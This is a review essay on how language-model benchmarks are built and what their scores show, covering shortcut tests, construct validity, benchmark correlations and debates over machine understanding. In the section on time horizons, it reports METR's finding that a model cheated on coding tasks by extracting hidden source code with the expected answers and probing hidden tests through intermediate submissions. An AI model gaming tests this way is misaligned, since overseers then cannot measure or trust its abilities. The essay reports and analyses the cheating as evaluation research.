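Yu and Zhou found that models were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when more nouns in an e-CARE item were replaced. The rate rose from 21% for items with at most two replaced nouns to 37% for items with eight or more. They suggest that each replacement removes some memorised association. But the same trend would appear if each replacement removed information needed for the answer, so the largest drops in the study are the weakest evidence of a shortcut.

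CLadder is a fairer test because the numbers remain, but replacing words with symbols sometimes damages the question. In the altered coffee example, the first part still says that people "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee", because the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink". In another example, X3 stands for freckles in the first part, but the question asks about X2, which had stood for the word "treatment", so even a careful reader couldn't be sure what the question means.

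These are two of only three altered questions that Yu and Zhou print in full. They chose the three because one model's confidence fell most on them, so such errors may be less common in the rest of the data. They acknowledge that replacing words like "drinking" can make the grammar awkward, but using the wrong symbol changes the question's meaning.

They ran several controls to show that the altered questions weren't simply harder. All of these used CLadder and five smaller models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters), so they don't directly address the large models or the other two benchmarks.

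One control used questions about observed probabilities, which don't involve an intervention. The symbols lowered scores on intervention questions by an average of 7.6 points but had no effect on the observation questions. Yu and Zhou take this as evidence that the symbols don't make questions harder in general. But the models averaged only 50.8% on the observation questions without the symbols, about the same as guessing, so those scores had little room to fall.

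Another control used CLadder questions that already had invented words in place of real ones. Replacing these words with symbols barely changed average accuracy. Again, accuracy had little room to fall, because three of the models were already close to chance and the other two each gave the same answer to at least 92% of the questions.

The scores on the invented words before any replacement are more useful. The same five models did better on intervention questions with real words, averaging 61.8%. The replacement program can't have caused this difference, because it hadn't yet altered either set. The drops on real words also depended on the topic, averaging 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but scores on questions about water rose by 8.8 points. This fits a model that draws on what it has read about vaccines, although the drops varied a lot between models.

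All nine large models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, which is less than they did. These figures are rough because about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

### Familiar content and people

People's reasoning also depends on familiar content, though Yu and Zhou give no human results. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday situations. In one, soup is on the stove, someone turns the stove on, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Most people got this right, but when the soup was on the table instead, they often missed that it would get colder.

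People averaged 71% overall. They scored 64% on questions about whether a distant place, such as a city, is north or south of someone, and 58% when the question was about a nearby object, such as a painting. A second group of 70 people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness can't explain all of the errors.

GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, both well above the human average. Many of the other models made errors similar to people's. Studdiford and Lupyan's results show that people's accuracy can change with a question's content even when the required knowledge seems to stay the same. Because the study didn't replace nouns with symbols, it doesn't measure how much accuracy people would lose under Caliper.

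### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical examination questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions for the test.

They argue that the medical reasoning is unchanged, so a model that really reasons should do equally well on both versions. All six models did worse on the altered one, even when prompted to reason step by step.

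| Model | Original, correct out of 68 | Altered, correct out of 68 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes three of the drops to different models than those shown here, but only the pairings shown here match the numbers of correct answers. The published confidence intervals also seem to come from a slightly larger set, because their endpoints are multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68. Neither problem affects the overall pattern.

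The main difficulty is the assumption that the change wouldn't affect a good reasoner. In the original version, a student only has to recognise the best option, but to choose "none of the other answers", they have to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. This is especially hard in medicine, where questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and the second-best option may still be reasonable.

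Students also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions, a loss of about a third. In the medical test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 30% of its correct answers, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost less. The comparison is rough because the questions and the students' starting scores were different, but it shows that a large drop is compatible with human reasoning.

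Tam and colleagues ran a similar test on 28 models with questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong option, scores stayed about the same. The drop therefore came from having to choose the phrase, not from its presence among the options.

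The drop was smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate a mathematical answer and then find that it is missing, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" also makes some questions ambiguous. One question asks what to call an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct option is "a fetus", but when that is removed, "an embryo" becomes a tempting answer. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, but GPT-4o did most of the screening, so some may have remained.

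After training on altered questions, the best version of Llama 3 8B scored 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, up from 28.5%, and its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. But when "none of the above" was a wrong option, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing "none of the above" more often.

None of this rules out memorisation in the medical test. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 63 of the original questions right, but on the altered versions DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer right and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 23 fewer. Both models answered the same questions, so the gap must come from a difference between the models. DeepSeek-R1 may rely less on familiar answers, or it may be better at eliminating options. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) had earlier used the same substitution on other benchmarks. In *None of the Others*, they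 say that researchers still need to compare models with people on this kind of test.

In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4) scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination. The questions were unaltered, so the scores don't show how these models would handle "none of the other answers" as an option.

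### Missing images and shuffled options

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested models on medical questions that come with images, such as X-rays or photographs of skin. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. The small drop on *JAMA* was to be expected, because clinicians had judged most of its questions answerable from the text.

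Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without them because it often declined to answer, which is arguably the best response. GPT-5's 37.7% means the questions contain clues to the answers, but GPT-5 may not use those clues when it has the image, as with other partial-input tests.

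Some of the clues came from the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the images fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. If GPT-5 could recognise the correct answer without the other options, replacing them shouldn't have mattered. It may have recognised the original set of options from its training data, or worked out the most likely answer from how the options related to one another. With the images, the unrelated options made the questions much easier, and GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%.

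Gu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and concluded that trivial changes easily disrupt models' performance. The results support this conclusion mainly for questions presented without their images.

| Model | Text only, original order | Text only, shuffled | With image, original order | With image, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 66.3 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 33.1 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
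| o3 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.7 | 33.7 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 0.6 | 46.3 | 46.9 |

Without the images, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by ten questions out of 175. A model that has to guess may favour certain positions, so this drop is weak evidence about its medical ability. With the images, only o4-mini's score fell, so shuffling didn't make the models less accurate overall when they had all the information they needed. Individual answers could still have changed in both directions without changing the average.

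In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the new images and repeated its old correct answers would have got nearly all of those questions wrong. GPT-5 answered about half correctly, so it was clearly using the images.

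Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. They don't report clinicians' scores on the two sets of images, which would have shown how much of the drop came from this.

Their combined robustness score also penalises a model in one test for behaviour it rewards in another. It counts against a model if its accuracy falls when they remove the images from the full benchmarks, but also if its accuracy stays above chance when they remove them from the 175 questions that require them. A model that used the images properly would lose accuracy in both tests.

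## Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

Like Gu and colleagues' robustness score, an ordinary benchmark score can be hard to interpret. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

Shortcuts are one threat to construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. A model that scores well on natural language inference without reading the premise is not doing inference. But a benchmark without shortcuts can still have the wrong name. For example, a set of school mathematics problems may test school mathematics well but be poor evidence about reasoning in general.

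### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains two standard checks using two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. The first is convergent validity: if both benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The second is discriminant validity: MATH results should agree more closely with FrontierMath results than with results on a geography quiz. If all three agree equally well, the scores are not evidence that the first two measure mathematics rather than some general ability to do well on benchmarks.

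Researchers often measure this agreement by ranking the models on each benchmark and calculating Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on MATH and B, A, C, D, E on FrontierMath. Two models have moved by one place each, so the squared changes in rank add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9. If the order on a geography quiz is A, E, C, D, B, two models have moved by three places each, so the sum is 18 and the correlation with MATH is 0.1. These results would support treating mathematics as a separate ability.

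### The case against general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset can't represent "language understanding" any better than the museum represents the world, and that expanding the dataset wouldn't help.

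One of the main examples Raji and colleagues give is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, data formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues count eight tasks in GLUE, of which four were inference tasks and none explored pragmatics, the way context affects what people mean. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

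The criticism of how GLUE's creators chose the tasks is persuasive. Exam writers can also include only a limited number of questions, but they can sample them from a syllabus, and GLUE's creators had no equivalent. The argument that no dataset could ever support a broad claim is less convincing. If the same models do best on nearly every task, even a haphazard selection of tasks will rank them roughly correctly, although it won't show which abilities put them ahead.

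Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, including error analysis, test suites like CheckList and adversarial tests like Niven and Kao's.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark creators support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these papers for relevance, and 29 experts then checked the remaining 522 and kept 445.

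One expert answered questions about each paper's task, scoring and claims, and the ability it set out to test. The researchers had 46 papers reviewed twice, and agreement between the reviews averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two answers matched about 76% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Practice | Share of papers (%) |
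|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2 |
| Reuse data from existing benchmarks | 42.6 |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10 |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compare results with a similar benchmark | 35.2 |
| Compare models with people | 32.4 |

Even when a paper gave a definition, 47.8% of the definitions concerned a disputed concept, such as harmlessness.

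Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

For the second, they suggest separately testing side skills, such as following a required answer format. To illustrate the third, they point out that the AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on its problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

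They also apply the recommendations to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics problems. They would automate the arithmetic so that calculation errors don't count as reasoning errors. This would have helped with Phi-2, which struggled on GSM-Symbolic mainly because of calculation. They are more cautious about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

The review covers what papers report, which is only indirect evidence of validity. A benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, and a carefully built one can still contain artifacts, as SNLI does.

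### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked benchmarks' names against models' results by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety concerns such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers gave the same label to benchmarks with similar stated aims, calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks, and compared pairs that shared a label with pairs that didn't.

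This analysis excludes eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored little better than the median one. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models used the expected answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

Sharing a label made little difference to how strongly capability benchmarks correlated. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, and only summarisation was distinct from the other categories.

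Results for individual questions supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first by estimating one overall ability for the model and then by estimating a separate ability for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, the separate estimates should give better predictions. They measured accuracy with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Separate estimates raised AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

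Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some correlations were near or below zero. The benchmarks may still be sound, because a word like "bias" can cover several problems. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) did differ as intended, since models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

Scores on benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to correlate with one another, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to test. Overall, a shared score format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared label did.

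### BBQ and bias

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is the clearest example of a test whose name may not match what it measures. In one item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is "Not answerable". A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have failed to recognize that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

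Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy's rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. Ignoring sign, its correlations with the reasoning benchmarks were 0.15 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a bias score, but accuracy is reported more often and is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

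This is good evidence that BBQ-accuracy doesn't measure bias alone, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning in particular. The bias benchmarks often agreed poorly with one another, so one of them could easily be closer to the reasoning group than to the other bias benchmarks. The reasoning group was also hard to distinguish from the knowledge group.

The choice of models may have made all the capability benchmarks look alike. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at most tasks. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for a general ability that affects most scores.

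### When benchmarks share a shortcut

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because the same shortcut works on both. SNLI and MultiNLI, for example, contain similar artifacts. Models that are better at exploiting these will do better on both, which will look like convergent validity. The artifacts wouldn't help with a geography quiz, so discriminant validity could look good as well.

Rank correlations also ignore how high the scores are. If leaked answers raised every model's score by ten points, the rankings and the correlation would stay the same.

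To find a shared shortcut, researchers have to change the questions. Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises, and Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to SQuAD.

### Separating abilities from model size

Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 papers, proposed a statistical model for estimating abilities from benchmark scores. The thesis dates from 2025 and appeared online in February 2026. It starts from a latent-factor model, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few abilities that they can't observe directly:

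$$x = Lf + e$$

Here *x* is a language model's list of scores and *f* is its list of hidden abilities, called factors. *L* gives how much each factor affects each score, and *e* is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a confusing question.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and it was moderately related to model size. Kearns interpreted it as a substitute for size and proposed making size an explicit cause of the abilities:

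$$f = w \log n + u$$

In this equation, *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is the effect of size on each ability and *u* is the remaining variation. The new model also allowed for scores levelling off near chance and near 100%. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single factor dominated.

Kearns credits much of this to including model size, but another result in the thesis suggests otherwise. A version that allowed for the levelling off but left out size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because the analysis allowed for the levelling off. Including size did improve the statistical model on standard measures that balance fit against complexity.

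When Kearns used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, the average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method. The improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks.

The factors also come without labels, so Kearns interprets them by looking at the tasks they affect most, such as counting objects or detecting sarcasm. But a factor could equally reflect a shortcut that works on several tasks. All the tasks were multiple choice, so the data can't show whether the factors would matter for other kinds of question.

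### The names of challenge sets

Challenge sets also need evidence that they test the skills they are named after. Naik and colleagues' negation test lowered scores largely by making the two sentences less alike, and a model can work out most of the answers in their numerical reasoning test from the position of a phrase.

To check discriminant validity, researchers can compare a negation test with a control that makes a similar change without negation, much as in the word overlap test. To check convergent validity, they need a second negation test built differently. Ribeiro and colleagues had two negation tests for detecting duplicate questions, and BERT did far worse on one than on the other.

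Rank correlations would be less useful here because studies of challenge sets often test few models. Naik and colleagues tested six, which is too few to estimate a correlation with any precision.

### Time horizons and cheating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

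The name of METR's "time horizon" suggests a general limit on the work a model can do, but critics dispute that it measures one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's results greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, partly because benchmarks favour tasks with clear success and failure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker on tasks requiring judgement than on coding.

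Even on the original coding tasks, the result can depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

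| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any method. Counting it as failure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules. That depends on whether the model follows the rules as well as on its ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

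METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the usual score could change even if the model's ability stayed the same. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores are useful evidence only if cheating didn't distort them too.

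## Whether correct answers show understanding

People who agree that a benchmark measures reading comprehension well may still disagree about whether a model with a high score understands what it reads. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a survey of 480 researchers in language processing. Just over half (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

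Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a model would fail a test nobody has tried yet. The rest is about what counts as understanding, which test scores can't settle.

### Form and meaning

The best-known argument that language models don't understand comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. It has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form, such as the words on a page, and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate.
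2. A model that only learns to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain the information needed to recover that relation.

If all three are true, such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two people live alone on separate islands and exchange messages in English through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the messages, then cuts one person off and replies in their place. The other person later sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, or writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with two sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to have nothing useful to say, because it has never encountered coconuts or bears.

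*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the debate, stresses that the story is meant to illustrate what the octopus's training lacked, not to serve as a practical test or predict which reply will expose the octopus.

Bender and Koller make the same point with a second example, in which a model is trained on a huge amount of Java code, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They agree that this would be ridiculously unfair, because the text of the programs contains no information about how to execute them. They think English text has the same gap.

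The argument applies only to models trained purely on form. Bender and Koller exempt models that also train on tasks such as reading comprehension, because those datasets specify how pieces of text are related in meaning. They also accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. Many recent models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, can process images as well as text. The argument therefore can't show that these models have learned no meaning, although it may still apply to words they learned only from text.

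Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning requires reference to real objects. "Justice" doesn't refer to any object, and people can think about a perpetual motion machine although none could exist. Someone who knows what a postage stamp is would accept one made of glass or one as large as a house, even if they had never considered such stamps. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. A stamp, roughly, is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, reference to real objects is only one part of meaning, and some concepts don't have it.

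Piantadosi and Hill also dispute the third premise. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the relations between those concepts. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. As evidence, they cite a model trained only on text that had learned much of how colours relate to one another.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a model that could extend a mapping between words and a simple world to words it hadn't been shown, even when the researchers rotated that world. It failed when they scrambled the mapping. Scrambling destroys the relations among the words that rotation preserves, so the model was apparently using those relations.

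The two sides partly agree. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, and Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment couldn't pick out a coconut. They disagree about whether knowing how words relate to one another, without knowing what they refer to, counts as knowing part of their meaning.

Bender and Koller also disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about what evidence is relevant. Bender and Koller use a model's training data to infer what the model lacks. Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can infer this from training data, because meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so researchers have to examine those states.

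*Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and treats language as only the totality of texts. It argues that critics who demand "grounded meaning" are applying a standard from their own theories. But its definition of language also comes from a theory, and it determines the answer just as Bender and Koller's definition of meaning does, but in the models' favour.

### Judging by behaviour

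In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" A similar argument about understanding runs as follows:

1. Understanding language consists of abilities that make a difference to behaviour.
2. If a system lacked some of these abilities, a fair test could reveal it.
3. If no fair test separates a system from one that understands, there is therefore nothing left to deny.

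*To Dissect an Octopus* replies to Bender and Koller that their octopus only has to send the right messages, so it isn't obvious why studying messages could never teach it to do so. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But an octopus that had learned how concepts relate to one another could produce suitable replies to many new messages without memorising them or learning what words refer to.

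Bender and Koller's claim about behaviour is also hard to refute. They say a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so such a system might pass a hundred tests and still fail the next one.

Their specific examples were easier to check, and some soon became outdated. They showed that GPT-2 couldn't do simple arithmetic and argued that no pure language model could. The blogger Gwern Branwen then gave similar questions to GPT-3, which answered the arithmetic correctly. It could also give reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, though only after careful prompting.

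It can be hard to decide whether a test is fair. When researchers asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird", which might mean it hadn't learned what "not" means. But BERT was trained to predict missing words rather than to make true statements, and people often write about what is unusual or false because the obvious isn't worth mentioning. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that even a perfect copy of a person would fail a test of factual accuracy if its task was to predict what appears on the web.

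Sceptics can also explain away every success. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the Winograd Schema Challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed it. She replied that the challenge would then be "not the test we thought it was". The essay treats her answer as prescient, because researchers later found artifacts in the schemas, but warns that someone who always responds like this can't learn from evidence.

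Challenge sets reduce this problem when researchers state the suspected shortcut in advance. Someone who claims that a model only checks for word overlap has to predict that it will answer "entailment" on every item in HANS, and that prediction can turn out to be false. But no difference in test scores could count for or against the philosopher John Searle's view that a machine following rules doesn't think even if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's.

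### More than one kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer take a position between the two camps. They describe human understanding as based on concepts, compact mental models of cause and effect that people can form from little data and use to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. Language models instead learn enormous numbers of correlations from text. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that success based on correlations at this scale might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They draw a comparison with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes extremely well without reasoning as a biochemist would.

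They don't conclude that good test scores establish even this kind of understanding. Tests designed for people may be unsuitable for a model that can use correlations no person would notice. They think that, at a large enough scale, every such test might contain enough correlations for a model to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They also ask whether the correlations should still be called "spurious", or the solutions "shortcuts", if using them gave a model abilities equivalent to a person's.

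Whether correct answers show understanding depends on how widely the rule behind them works. Word overlap is a shortcut because it fails on sentences like those in HANS. If a set of correlations gave the right answer in every case anyone cared about, no failure would justify calling them a shortcut, although people might still want to know how they worked.

The claim that models have a different kind of understanding from people can become empty, because it can be made to fit any success or failure. It is more informative when researchers can specify how a model's answers should differ from people's. *CogGym* (2026) gives an example from a number game, in which people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which others are likely to follow it too. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered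 that it was likely in all ten attempts, because all the numbers are odd.

The models' answer, "odd numbers", fits the examples, so it isn't a mistake. People apparently also considered narrower rules, such as numbers in the teens and thirties. The item shows that recent models can generalise from examples in a way that few people would. We can't tell from it how common such differences are, because the researchers picked it for the disagreement between models and people.

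### Potemkin understanding

An exam can test whether a student understands a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions about it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so exam writers can choose questions that catch all of them. A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, and could still answer these questions correctly. They call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were fake fronts.

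They define this formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts for which

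$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In words, a person who gets everything in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is. Some correctly believe that its three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some believe that they have 5, 8 and 5, and some accept any three-line poem. A single poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone set. Both mistaken groups would accept it as a haiku, so anyone who rejects it must have the correct idea.

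Suppose a model accepts every poem about nature as a haiku and rejects all others. It would pass a test that asks it to reject a non-haiku about traffic, although it doesn't know what a haiku is. A keystone set is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone set correctly but misinterprets the concept in other cases.

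Keystone tests are valid for language models when $\mathcal{F}_l$, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals $\mathcal{F}_h$. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the tests would also work if models had only some of the misunderstandings that people have. The tests fail when models have other misunderstandings that the questions don't detect.

### Defining a concept and using it

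Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins, cases where a model appears to understand a concept but can't apply it correctly. They treated a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding, and asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a slant rhyme, a dominant strategy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

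The researchers then tested whether models that had correctly defined a concept could also use it. A model had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, or edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

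The table gives the percentage of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33.0 | 62 | 52 |
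| All models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

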